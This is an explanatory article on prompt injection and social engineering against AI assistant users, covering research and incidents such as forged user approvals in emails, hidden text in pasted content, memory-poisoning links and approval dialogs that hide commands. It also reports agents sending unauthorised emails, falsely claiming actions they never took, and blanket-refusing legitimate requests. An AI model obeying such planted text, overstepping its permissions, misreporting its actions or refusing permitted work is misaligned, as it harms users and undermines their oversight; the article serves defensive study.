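# Prompt Injection and Social Engineering Attacks on Users of AI Assistants

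## What an AI assistant reads and where its user stands

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a product built on a language model, a program that produces text in response to text. It answers a user's questions and may also read the user's files and act with the user's accounts. Its users face two kinds of attack. Prompt injection is text, planted in the material a model works from, that makes the model serve someone other than the person it works for. Social engineering means using deception, false authority, urgency or misplaced trust to get someone to act against their own interest. The two often occur in the same incident, since a hijacked assistant can mislead its user and a misled user can give hostile text to an assistant.

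### What goes into the context

A model responds to the text it is given, which engineers call the context. In a modern assistant, the user writes very little of it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, describes the context as a list of messages, each labeled by source. System messages come from OpenAI. Developer messages come from whoever built the application, which might be a shop, a bank or OpenAI itself. User messages hold what the person typed, but can also hold other data supplied by the application. Assistant messages hold the model's own earlier output, and tool messages hold the output of other programs.

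The developer's instructions usually come first. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls them the system prompt and gives the example of an instruction to be a helpful and concise financial assistant. The user's request follows. The application may then add documents that neither the developer nor the user wrote. In retrieval-augmented generation, software looks up material relevant to the question, such as company reports or web pages, and adds it to the context before the model answers.

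Many assistants also keep notes, called memory, that carry over from one conversation to the next. A note can remain after the page or email it came from is gone, so text that entered the context in one session can return in another.

Users see only part of what an assistant reads. According to OpenAI, they typically see their own messages, the assistant's replies and, in some cases, its exchanges with tools. They may not know that developer or system messages exist. Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and the user sees at most a summary of it. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the software drops some of it, and the user may not know which parts the model still has.

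### What tools add

A tool is a program that the assistant can call, such as a web browser, calendar, mail client, or payment service. A system or developer message lists the available tools and how to call them. The model writes a message addressed to one of them, and the application runs the tool and adds the result to the context as a new message. The model then runs again on the longer context, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a message that ends its turn.

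An assistant that works through a task in several such steps is an agent. Each step can bring in text from a stranger and can also change something in the world. OpenAI cites sending an email and deleting a file as examples of actions that are hard or impossible to undo.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) contrasts agents with plain chatbots. A model without memory or tools takes one input and returns one output, so filtering both is enough. An agent keeps information across sessions, makes plans and uses tools with real privileges. A document it retrieves in a routine search can corrupt its memory and affect an unrelated session weeks later. Harm can also come from a chain of actions even when the user authorised each one.

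Research on these attacks began with a test assistant that Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) built for *Not what you've signed up for*. It had a modest set of tools for searching the web, viewing the page the user had open, fetching a web address, reading and sending email, looking through an address book and storing notes. They built it before products of this kind were on the market, and later found that it closely resembled them.

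### Whose instructions count

A model's context can contain text from many writers, so OpenAI ranks the instructions the model should follow. OpenAI's own fixed rules come first, then system messages, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and a layer of softer defaults. Tool outputs, file attachments, images and quoted text have no authority by default, so the model should treat any instruction inside them as information. Most untrusted content, meaning anything in the context that neither the developer nor the user wrote, appears in this material.

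The words "by default" matter because users often delegate authority, either outright or by the nature of the task. Someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature expects it to follow the project's own instruction files. Someone who asks an assistant to carry out the steps on a company web page gives that page some of their authority, though an attacker may have altered the page since they last looked. OpenAI asks the model to judge the limits of this delegation by context and common sense. The model should ignore instructions unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk, and ask when an instruction might be intended but could do serious damage. This describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully match it.

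### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

NIST distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection by who the attacker is. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's main user, who types instructions meant to override the developer's. In one of OpenAI's examples, a customer tells a car dealer's chatbot to disregard its orders and sell a car for a dollar, which would harm the dealer if it worked. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who does not use the assistant. They plant instructions in something they control that the assistant will read during a task, such as a web page, a shared document or an email. NIST notes that in many cases the main user is the one harmed.

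OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), written for its customers, defines prompt injection more narrowly, as "a type of social engineering attack specific to conversational AI" in which the attacker is always a third party, neither the user nor the AI. The comparison with phishing is fair, since both attacks pass off a stranger's wishes as a legitimate request. Anyone assessing a user's risk still needs to distinguish them, because an alert user can defeat a phishing email but not text that the assistant reads in a message the user hasn't opened. The term "social engineering" is therefore best kept for the deception of people.

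In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an OpenAI model, was told to translate a text into French but instead followed an instruction inside the text. A day later, the programmer Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed calling this prompt injection, after SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and a poorly written program runs them. The phrase had already appeared on Twitter that May. Within days of Willison's post, Twitter users were doing it for fun to a recruitment startup's bot. In November, *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) examined two versions against GPT-3: goal hijacking, in which the model performs the attacker's task instead of its own, and prompt leaking, in which it reveals the developer's instructions. Simple handwritten inputs were enough for both. In all these cases,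 the attacker was the person typing. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker can be someone else and the target an innocent user, and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat.

### Why jailbreaking is something else

Jailbreaking is an attempt, usually by the user, to get a model past the restrictions on what it may produce, for instance to obtain instructions it would normally refuse to give. People have confused it with prompt injection for years, as Willison (2024) complained in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. By his test, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an attack is prompt injection only if an application has joined untrusted text to a trusted prompt. The confusion was not limited to beginners. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* describes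 a change of mind on the question, prompted by an exchange that included Goodside, Willison and Greshake.

Jailbreaking and prompt injection techniques overlap. An attacker can put a jailbreak inside a planted web page, and Greshake and colleagues found that Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a jailbreak prompt but complied when the same kind of text came from an outside source. The wording of an attack therefore doesn't always show which kind it is. Who wrote the text and whom it could harm are more reliable guides.

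Some users deliberately misuse a model by jailbreaking it or having it write malware and scam emails. Chu leaves that subject to a separate literature, and what follows concerns users who meant no harm.

### The user as channel, approver and victim

Such a user can occupy three positions in an attack, and most accounts of prompt injection dwell only on the harm at the end.

A user is a channel when they carry hostile content into an assistant or out to other people. Greshake and colleagues cite an exploit in which a website secretly adds instructions to text that a visitor copies and then pastes into ChatGPT as a question. They also suggest that attackers could persuade people to try a prompt in a language they do not read by promising a surprising answer. Pasted text is hard to police because it is labelled as the user's own message and carries the user's authority. OpenAI tells its models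 to infer where the foreign text begins and ends, and to check with the user before doing anything with serious consequences. Users can also spread hostile content through their accounts. NIST describes a malicious email that makes the assistant in a mail client send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list, and the recipients see a message from someone they know.

As approver, the user decides whether the assistant may act. OpenAI often designs its agents to ask for final confirmation before they complete a purchase or send an email, and advises users to check both the action and any information it would share. This relies heavily on a person who sees only part of the context and has probably delegated the task to save time. In the rules for its models, OpenAI warns that constant requests for permission over trivial actions "could habituate the user to automatically confirming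 all requests". But an assistant that asks too rarely could do damage before the user has a chance to stop it. OpenAI proposes agreeing the limits of a task beforehand. For a business trip, these might be the dates, the hotel's location, a budget of $4,000 and a deadline for the bookings.

The victim is whoever bears the loss, which may be money, private data or control of an account. An attack may also impair the victim's judgement, which is easier to overlook. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks an assistant to research apartments, and text planted in a listing makes it recommend that listing regardless of the user's criteria. Although nothing is stolen, the user makes a large decision on advice that someone else manipulated, and may never find out.

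One person can be the channel, the approver and the victim of an attack within a few minutes. In an example from OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a user pastes in an article on productivity and asks for help with an email to colleagues about it. The pasted text ends with an instruction, which the user has apparently not noticed, to search the user's mail for social security numbers and forward them to an outside address. The user has become the channel by pasting it. OpenAI intends the model to draft the email, point out the instruction and ask whether the user really wants it carried out, which makes the user the approver. The example ends there, but a user who says yes in a hurry also becomes the victim.

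Different people can also hold these positions. For example, an employee may paste the text, a manager may approve the action, and a customer's records may leak.

### The morning's email

Much of what follows uses one example. A person has twelve unread emails one morning and asks an assistant to summarise them. The assistant can search and read the mailbox, look up contacts, save notes and send mail. Eleven of the emails are genuine, but an attacker wrote the twelfth, which looks like a delivery notice and contains a passage meant for the assistant.

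When the model writes its summary, its context looks roughly like this:

| Part of the context | In the example | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's instructions | How to behave as a mail assistant, and which tools it can call | The company behind the product |
| Memory | Notes from earlier sessions | The assistant, drawing on earlier conversations and documents |
| User's request | One sentence asking for a summary | The user |
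| Tool result | Twelve emails | Eleven ordinary correspondents and one attacker |

The attacker needed only an email address to send the text. Greshake and colleagues call this active delivery, as opposed to planting text on a web page and waiting for an assistant to retrieve it. The user has done nothing careless. They asked for a summary of their unopened mail, and the assistant cannot summarise the twelfth message without reading what the attacker wrote.

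The user has asked the assistant only to read these messages and report on them, not to search older mail or send anything, although it has the tools for both. OpenAI describes a broader request, in which a user asks an agent to respond to overnight email and an attacker's message leads it to find and share the user's bank statements. OpenAI advises users to ask for specific things and to avoid instructions as broad as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". When the request is narrow, it is at least easier to see that the user didn't ask for a search for bank statements.

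An assistant that reads a fake delivery notice may respond in several ways. It may tell the user that the notice is fake. It may repeat the attacker's story in its summary, so that the user pays a fee on a parcel that does not exist. It may ask the user to approve a reply with a bank statement attached. Or it may forward the message to a colleague, whose own assistant then reads it.

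## How planted text takes control of an assistant

When a user asks an assistant to summarise twelve emails, the assistant's context labels the request as the user's and the emails as the output of a tool. An attacker who wrote one of the emails can still get the assistant to follow instructions in it, because the labels influence how the model treats the text but don't force it to ignore those instructions.

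### One sequence of tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before the model runs, the application joins the developer's instructions, the notes, the request and the emails into one sequence. Special tokens mark where each message begins and its role, such as user or tool. The model computes which token is likely to come next, adds it to the sequence, and repeats. Every token in the sequence, including the attacker's, can affect that computation.

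*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that a model only predicts the next token, without separating data from instructions. Developers can train a model to give text after a user marker more authority than text after a tool marker, but this is a learned tendency that an attacker can try to overcome.

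Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether role markers determine which role a model assigns to a piece of text. They built probes, small classifiers that estimate the assigned role from the model's internal activity. They trained the probes on identical passages of web text wrapped in different role markers, so the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. They then relabelled user messages from 200 real conversations as tool output. In four open models, the style of the messages affected the assigned role more than the label did. The probes still classed the text as the user's with an average probability of 76% to 88%, and the probability for the correct label, tool output, never exceeded 20%.

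The same scores predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues gave an agent web pages to summarise and planted in them a request to send out a secret file. They varied only the text around the request, which in some versions attributed the request to the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest user scores to 70% in the group with the highest.

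A second experiment makes it more likely that style is a cause and not just a sign. The researchers forged passages in the style of a model's own private reasoning and added them to harmful requests. Six OpenAI models complied about 60% of the time. When the researchers reworded the forgeries in a different style but kept the argument, compliance fell to 10%. They used the probes only on open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the internal explanation is less certain for the largest commercial models.

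Labels and training stop familiar attacks. In another test by Ye and colleagues, a plain fake user command in a web page succeeded at most 2% of the time against every model but one. Adding forged reasoning to the same command raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%. The researchers conclude that the models had memorised known attack patterns instead of learning to track where text comes from.

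Planted text can take control of an assistant partly because developers train assistants to carry out requests. A model without this training might respond to a sum by writing another sum, since that is a plausible continuation. Developers also train assistants to treat tool output only as information. The two kinds of training conflict when a tool returns an email containing something that reads like a request.

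### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a database attack that programmers can prevent with parameterised queries. The programmer sends the database a command with blanks in it, and the database treats anything a website visitor enters only as a value for a blank, so it cannot run as a command. According to David C, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare.

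A prompt has no field that keeps data separate from instructions. An application can put tags around an email to mark it as data, which makes attacks harder, but the model still processes the tagged text in the same computation as the rest of the prompt.

Strictly separating data from instructions would also block some of the tasks that people want assistants for. A database can store a name without reacting to it, but an assistant has to react to an email to summarise it, and sometimes it should act on what it finds. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and mentions that the department head has approved it. If the approval is real, an assistant that ignores everything in the email fails at its job.

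David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into acting on its behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model, on this view, is "inherently confusable", so designers should limit the damage a successful attack can do. OpenAI similarly called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" in a December 2025 post about its browser, quoted by Fortune (2025).

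### From override to false permission

The best-known injections are crude commands telling the model to disregard its instructions and do something else. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), a direct instruction to AI agents in a Wikipedia article was once enough. As models became better at resisting such commands, attackers began using con artists' techniques.

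OpenAI describes an email that outside researchers reported to it in 2025. The email looked like a colleague's follow-up to a meeting about restructuring, with a list of routine tasks. Further down, it included a claim that the recipient's assistant was fully authorised to retrieve employee profiles, and a request to submit an employee's name and address to a supposed compliance system. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user had asked for deep research on the day's emails about a new employee process.

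The fake delivery notice could use either method. In the crude version, the passage tells the assistant to stop summarising, find the latest bank statement and send it to an outside address. A current assistant would probably ignore this, and might warn the user, because the request has nothing to do with summarising mail and its wording resembles thousands of known attacks.

In the other version, the notice says the courier is holding a parcel until it receives proof of address, and that the recipient signed up for automatic confirmation last month and agreed that their assistant could reply with a recent statement. The notice contains no instruction to ignore anyone. Sending the reply would be proper only if the user really agreed to it, and the email contains no evidence that they did. The user asked for a summary, so the assistant should still only report the claim.

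*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) classifies injections and separates off-topic attacks, like the crude version, from on-topic ones. A defence that restricts an assistant to the actions its task needs can block some off-topic requests. On-topic requests are harder to filter because they resemble the material the assistant is supposed to use. The paper also distinguishes attacks that change what an assistant stores for later. The mail assistant can save notes, so the notice might get it to record that the user approves such replies.

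### Judging a request by its context

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian try to explain what the assistant gets wrong when it accepts a false permission. They use contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004. Under this theory, a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of its setting, and no information is private or public in itself. Five parameters describe the norms. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the theory to cover actions as well as disclosures of information.

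| Parameter | Question for the assistant | In the delivery notice |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who is making the request? | An attacker posing as a courier |
| Receiver | Who would get the result? | Whoever controls the reply address |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake? | The user's |
| Information type | What data or action is involved? | Emailing a bank statement |
| Transmission principle | What authority permits it? | An agreement that the user never made |

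An injection can supply a false value for at least one parameter, chosen so that the action the attacker wants would be appropriate if the value were true. A forged system message misstates the sender, while an invented approval misstates the transmission principle. An attacker can also leave the parameters unchanged and try to change what the assistant considers legitimate, for example by warning that the user will lose an important client unless someone replies today.

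To test existing defences against false permission, the researchers generated 4,200 pairs of professional emails, with the two emails in each pair differing in a single clause. In one version, the clause claimed authority, for example by saying that company policy had already cleared the recipient's assistant to reply. In the other, the clause was neutral, sometimes a remark that an automated reply would be fine. The researchers gave each email to an assistant under each of two user requests. The restrictive request asked only for something like a summary, so the assistant should never have sent a reply. The permissive request asked it to send confirmations.

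Two classifiers from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, could not tell the authority-claiming emails from the neutral ones. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian report AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59. AUROC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen authority-claiming email a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen neutral one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The classifiers receive only the email, not the user's request, and they check for the vocabulary of known injections, which the researchers had deliberately kept out. A better classifier of the same kind would still fall short because it would have no information about what the user allowed.

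The second defence was SecAlign-70B, a version of the open model LLaMA-3.3-70B with extra training to resist injections. Under the restrictive request, the original model sent an unauthorised reply to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority, while SecAlign did so for 88.2%. The researchers suggest that the extra training targeted the form of known attacks, or was designed for a simpler setting in which the assistant never needs to act on outside content.

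The original model also replied without permission to 49.8% of the neutral emails, and SecAlign to 85.1%, so the false claim of authority added only three or four percentage points. Both models' main failure was going beyond what the user had asked them to do. On a separate set of 4,300 injections written by people, neither model sent anything, but SecAlign flagged only 54.6% of them to the user, compared with 89.8% for the original.

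### An attacker that revises its emails

The fixed emails work much less often on newer models. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the emails from the paired set produced an unauthorised reply in 0.67% of cases. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then had a second copy of the model write the attacks. This copy had the target's system prompt, received a critique after each failure, and could revise its email up to 15 times in each of three runs. These attacks succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios.

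The most common successful trick was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it lower down in the email thread. The assistant flagged a stranger's claim that the user had approved a reply, but when the same approval appeared to be in the user's own words, the assistant treated it as the user's instruction.

These conditions favoured the attacker. A real attacker would rarely see the assistant's refusals or know its system prompt, and the researchers had told the attacking model that forged quotations work best. They had also told the assistant to send emails without ever asking the user first. But the attack did not depend much on feedback, since the attacker's first email succeeded in 61.4% of cases. The best emails also worked unchanged on other models, with success rates from 63.3% for GPT-5.4 to 92.6% for Gemini 3 Pro.

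Vague delegation can lead an assistant to exceed its permissions even without an attacker. In 100 scenarios, a colleague's message contained one request that the assistant had permission to carry out, such as updating a tracker, and one that it did not, such as confirming a commitment to an outside company. GPT-5.2 sent the unauthorised email in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user explicitly stated that outside messages needed their approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

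### The impossibility argument

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian go further and argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests. Their argument has four premises:

1. Whether an action is appropriate depends on facts outside the message, such as whether the user really gave permission.
2. An attacker can misstate those facts in a message that looks just like a genuine one.
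3. When the assistant has to decide, it has no evidence that separates the two cases.
4. Its decision can depend only on what it observes, so it must treat both cases alike.

Suppose the assistant acts on such a message with probability p. It errs with probability p if the message is an attack, and with probability 1 − p if the message is genuine and it should have acted. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is a half or more. An assistant that never acts on such messages is safe from this attack, but it also fails every honest sender whose message looks the same.

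The general claim is informal. An appendix proves the arithmetic only for cases where a genuine message and an attack are indistinguishable, and the researchers say the proof does not show that such cases exist in every deployment. The premise to question is therefore that the assistant has no evidence. The mail assistant could search the user's sent mail for the supposed agreement, check a cryptographic signature, or ask the user. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that checks like these can remove the ambiguity, but reply that each covers only some claims, while attackers can keep inventing others. Their reply is plausible, but it is a prediction about how often assistants will be unable to tell a genuine message from an attack, which the proof does not establish.

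The two errors also rarely do equal harm. Withholding a bank statement from a real courier delays a parcel by a day, but sending it to a criminal may harm the user far more. The theorem limits how low the two error rates can go together, but it doesn't limit the harm in the same way, so a strong bias towards refusal may be worthwhile where wrongly complying would do serious harm. Asking the user is often better, since they usually know whether they agreed to something, although a hurried person may approve without reading.

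*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proposes a standard that doesn't depend on whether the attacker's story is true. It compares an agent with a reference agent that releases only what the user's plan allows. The agent counts as secure if an injection reveals nothing more about the user's data than the reference agent would disclose. A reply to a meeting request can pass this test, while sending a secret that the plan never releases fails it. The drawback is that an assistant held to this standard can't respond to a genuine new reason to share something outside the plan.

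The impossibility argument therefore supports less than the paper's title suggests. It shows only that an assistant acting alone on claims it can't check can't avoid both kinds of mistake. The argument doesn't apply to an assistant that checks, asks or works within a narrow plan, though such an assistant is less independent.

### Scams aimed at agents

*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, November 2026) tests whether agents actually check claims, and the results are discouraging. The benchmark simulates a world of more than 30 applications, in which a personal agent can make payments, read passwords and call the user's contacts. The attacker, played by GPT-5.4, can only send the agent messages. In a typical task, it poses as the user's mother at a hospital, asks for $50 for parking and food, and works up to larger sums. The benchmark has 160 tasks in Chinese and 160 in English.

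The researchers ran each task twice. In the second run, the attacker also injected commands into the conversation, such as an order to ignore the safety rules and transfer the money at once. The table gives the five measures for two models on the Chinese tasks, first without and then with these commands.

| Measure | Definition | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Average amount the user loses per task | ¥53 → ¥496 | ¥142 → ¥46 |
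| Verification | Share of the checkable claims raised that the agent checks | 9.5% → 11.9% | 17.9% → 17.3% |
| Recognition | Average turn at which the agent identifies the attack and keeps refusing | 39.8 → 37.7 | 39.2 → 36.0 |
| Attack success | Share of tasks with an unauthorised transfer or leaked credentials | 18.1% → 68.8% | 35.0% → 15.6% |
| Ungrounded claims | Number of times the agent reports an action it never took | 64 → 18 | 195 → 215 |

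The benchmark also scores leaked information by its sensitivity, separately from money.

Injected commands made GPT-5.4 far more vulnerable to the scam but made Opus 4.6 less vulnerable. He et al. attribute the improvement in Opus to its training against injections, which let it recognize the commands as a sign of a scam. Without the commands, the model saw only a plausible story from a relative.

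GPT-5.4's low failure rate seems to have had a different cause. The researchers conclude that it came from blanket refusal, with little ability to tell a scam from a real request, since the model refused 45.0% of legitimate requests in Chinese and completed only 27.5%. A direct command could apparently overcome that reluctance. Similarly, adding safety rules to the model's prompt cut successful scams to 0.6%, but 45.0% still succeeded once the attacker added injected commands.

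The explanation for both models is inferred from scores, since no experiment isolated the cause, but the pattern itself looks solid. On the English tasks, GPT-5.4 rose from 43.1% to 72.5%, while Opus 4.6 fell from 40.6% to 23.8%. GPT-6, tested only in Chinese, rose from 16.9% to 42.5%. Resistance to scams and resistance to injected commands are evidently separate abilities, so a good score on one is weak evidence of a good score on the other.

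Every model failed some tasks, and each checked less than a third of the suspicious claims it could have checked. Some falsely reported taking safety measures, such as calling the police. Attacks succeeded much more often when the agent could not reach the user's family to confirm a story. But checking a claim settles the doubt only if the attacker doesn't control the answer, and at the hardest level, accomplices answered in the family's place. In one such task, the model DeepSeek-v4 contacted all five available sources, heard the same lie from each, and sent $6,550 in six payments.

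### Attacks that stay close to the user's task

An attacker can change the result of a task the assistant is already doing, without giving it a new one. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) call this task tampering in *Beyond Instruction Override*. In one of their cases, a user asks an agent to settle a buyer's complaint about a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which allows $899.99. The agent still issues a refund, but it pays $1,074.99 because the buyer's evidence cites a made-up rule that adds repair costs.

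When planted text contains no command, as in these cases, Zhang and colleagues use its source's authority to decide whether it is an injection. They count the text as an injection if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no right to determine. If the source does have that right, a false statement is ordinary misinformation. A courier, for example, is the proper source for a delivery date, but not for whether the user has agreed to share a bank statement.

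The researchers built 90 such cases and, for each, wrote up to six kinds of false justification for the same harmful result. Across five models without added defences, 17.0% of attacks succeeded. Direct statements of the attacker's goal succeeded 15.0% of the time, false rules 21.2%, and false statements about the current situation 18.6%. A defence that detects and removes injections cut the success rate to 2.4% for direct statements, but only to 12.1% for false statements about the situation. Another defence, which restricts the tools an agent may call, barely helped because the agent was using the right tool with the wrong amount. Success rates may be higher in ordinary use, because each request named the record that should decide the outcome, and most users give less guidance than that.

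True details can serve an attacker as well. Han, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ContextLure*, consider someone who can read a user's earlier conversation with an assistant, perhaps through a malicious plugin, but cannot change it. The attacker picks out a real detail, such as a failed payment, and cites it in one later message as the reason for an unauthorised action. On AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated agent tasks, this succeeded 33.8% of the time against the model Qwen3.5-27B, compared with 20.3% for the benchmark's own attacks. (The abstract gives 67.4%, but in the results table that figure is the share of users' legitimate tasks that the agent completed.)

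Access to the conversation explains only part of the gain. The best competing method reached 32.3% on the same tasks. In a separate comparison, rewriting the message to sound urgent or important raised success from 24.6% to 38.0% without using details from the chat, and adding those details raised it to 44.6%. The conversations were synthetic and only five messages long.

This attack nevertheless gets around the most obvious check, which is for the assistant to look back through the chat. The payment did fail, as the message says, but that doesn't authorize anyone to send the money to a new recipient.

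## How users carry attacks to their own assistants and to other people

Planted text has no effect until an assistant reads it. Users often bring it to the assistant themselves through ordinary actions like pasting a passage, uploading a document, clicking a link, installing an extension or connecting an account. A hijacked assistant can then send the attack from the user's account to people who trust the user.

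### Pasted text and shared documents

When someone copies an article from a web page and pastes it into an assistant, the assistant receives every character in the selection, which may include text the person couldn't see. Attackers hide text by making it white on a white background, setting its font size to zero or using invisible Unicode characters, according to Tom's Guide's *Hackers can use prompt injection attacks to hijack your AI chats*. A chat box that drops the formatting may make white or tiny text visible, but someone who has just pasted three pages has little reason to reread them. Whether or not the hidden text becomes visible, it reaches the assistant labelled as the user's own message.

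An uploaded document can hide text in the same ways. An attachment should have no authority of its own, but the user has usually asked the assistant to work from it. In an example that Tom's Guide takes from a security company, a business uploads a market research report for analysis, unaware that the file contains an instruction to share the business's confidential prices.

A file that a user shares once can affect every later conversation with the assistant. The security news site BeyondMachines describes a PDF, presented as an update to company policy, that made ChatGPT save a rule to its memory. ChatGPT then began every conversation by reading a particular email from the attacker and following the instructions in it. This was one of several attacks that the security company Radware (2026) announced in January under the name ZombieAgent. OpenAI had patched the flaw on 16 December 2025,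 according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*.

### Links that fill in the prompt

Most major assistants accept a question as part of a web address. Clicking such a link opens the assistant with the question already in the box, and some assistants answer it immediately. Many websites use such links for buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". The button takes the user to the genuine assistant at its usual address, but the website has written the prompt, which the assistant receives where the user's own words normally go.

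Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were using these buttons to plant preferences in assistants' memories, a practice it named AI recommendation poisoning. A typical prompt is an instruction to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. The user gets the summary they wanted, but when they ask weeks later which supplier to choose, the assistant may favour that company. The user has no reason to connect this advice with the button.

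Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found about 50 distinct prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. One of the companies sold security products. Besides requesting trust, some prompts inserted whole passages of marketing copy. Every case involved a real business, and none involved a known criminal. Free tools, marketed as a way to "build presence in AI memory", make the links easy to produce.

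These figures count attempts. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked or how many assistants stored the preference, so the figures don't show how often the practice works. Microsoft does say that the effect varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, behaviour that people had reported earlier no longer occurred. The count also covers only links in emails, so it misses any button that appeared only on a website. The practice is evidently common enough to have its own tools. It can plausibly work, since planted memories reached later tasks in four of the five memory systems that *MemoryDojo* (2026) tested against a background of harmless conversation history.

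Several of the prompts came from sites offering health or financial advice, where a biased recommendation could do serious harm. Microsoft also points out that many of the sites have comment sections and forums. An assistant that treats a site as a trusted source may also trust what strangers post there, so a company's marketing trick could unintentionally help a criminal manipulate the assistant.

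Criminals could also use such a link directly. Varonis' *Reprompt* describes an attack on Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. When the victim clicks a genuine Microsoft link, Copilot runs the attacker's prompt as if the victim had typed it. Copilot's protection against leaking data covered only its first web request, so the researchers' prompt told Copilot to do everything twice. Copilot then took further instructions from the attacker's server, even after the victim closed the chat. Microsoft had patched the flaw by late January 2026.

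Varonis advises users to read any prompt that appears automatically before they run it, which is sensible when the assistant waits for the user to press Enter. In this attack the assistant didn't wait, so users could read the prompt first only by decoding the web address before clicking.

### Extensions and connected accounts

Extensions and skills add to what an assistant can do. An extension is software, while a skill is a package of instructions for a particular kind of task. The user sees a name, a short description and perhaps a list of permissions, but the assistant receives a separate description of what the tool does and when to call it. Chu warns that the maker of a malicious tool can hide instructions in this second description to extract data, and that an agent can't tell such a tool from a legitimate one. Choosing a reputable maker helps, but its software can still have flaws.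 Chu cites ShadowPrompt, a vulnerability in the browser extension for Claude.

When a user connects an email account to an assistant, there may be no hostile content involved yet. The user clicks to allow access on their mail provider's consent screen, which gives the assistant access to a mailbox that anyone can write to. In one version of the ZombieAgent attack, the attacker only had to send an email and wait. eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* explains that when the victim asked ChatGPT to do something with their Gmail account, it read the attacker's message along with the rest.

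Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim never clicks on anything the attacker sent. The user still has to use the feature as intended, by connecting the mailbox, perhaps months earlier, and then asking for help with it.

### Approval requests that mislead

How well a permission request protects the user depends on the information in it, and the assistant often writes the request from a context that includes the attacker's text. The user may therefore be judging the assistant's description of an action without seeing the action itself.

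Checkmarx's *Bypassing AI Agent Defenses With Lies-In-The-Loop* describes how the security company's researchers attacked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. They posted a bug report containing instructions for the assistant on GitHub, a site where developers share code. When a developer asked Claude Code to deal with the report, it prepared to run the researchers' command and, as instructed, added a long stretch of harmless text that pushed the command off the top of the window. The developer saw a reasonable plan and a question about whether to proceed. In a more elaborate version, the harmless text was a security review that offered to fix a serious flaw.

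The command only opened a calculator, but it could have been anything the developer's account had permission to run. No developer in the tests noticed the problem, according to Security Boulevard's *Checkmarx Surfaces Lies-in-the-Middle Attack to Compromise AI Tools* (2025). Checkmarx doesn't say how many took part, and it acknowledges that the attack doesn't work on every run. The tests therefore show that the trick can fool professionals, but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

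Scrolling up would have exposed the command in that demonstration, but it may not always be enough. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Lies-in-the-Loop” Attack Undermines AI Safety Dialogs* summarises later work in which Checkmarx found that attackers can also alter the short summary of an action, and can exploit flaws in how a program displays formatted text to show a harmless command in place of the dangerous one.

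Attackers can also plant instructions that take effect when the user gives a reply meant for something else. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) gives the example of a document with a hidden instruction that takes effect only when the user says yes. The assistant summarises the document and asks an ordinary question, the user says yes, and the assistant records that the user is exempt from a login check. Tom's Guide describes a demonstration at the Black Hat security conference in which people asked Gemini to summarise their calendars and then thanked it. Instructions hidden in calendar invitations caused Gemini to turn off lights, open windows and start boilers in their homes.

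Repetition makes these attacks easier, as OpenAI's warning about habituation suggests. In a long task, nearly every approval request is harmless, so a user who approves them all without reading is almost always right. An attacker needs only one harmful request that looks like the earlier ones. Some products reduce the number of requests by letting a classifier approve actions that seem safe, but the classifier can also miss dangerous ones.

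### Attacks that arrive from someone the recipient knows

Suppose the fake delivery notice causes the mail assistant to forward it to one of the user's colleagues. The colleague receives an email from the user's real name and address, perhaps in a conversation the two were already having. Checking the sender, the usual advice against phishing, would reassure the colleague because the message did come from the user's account.

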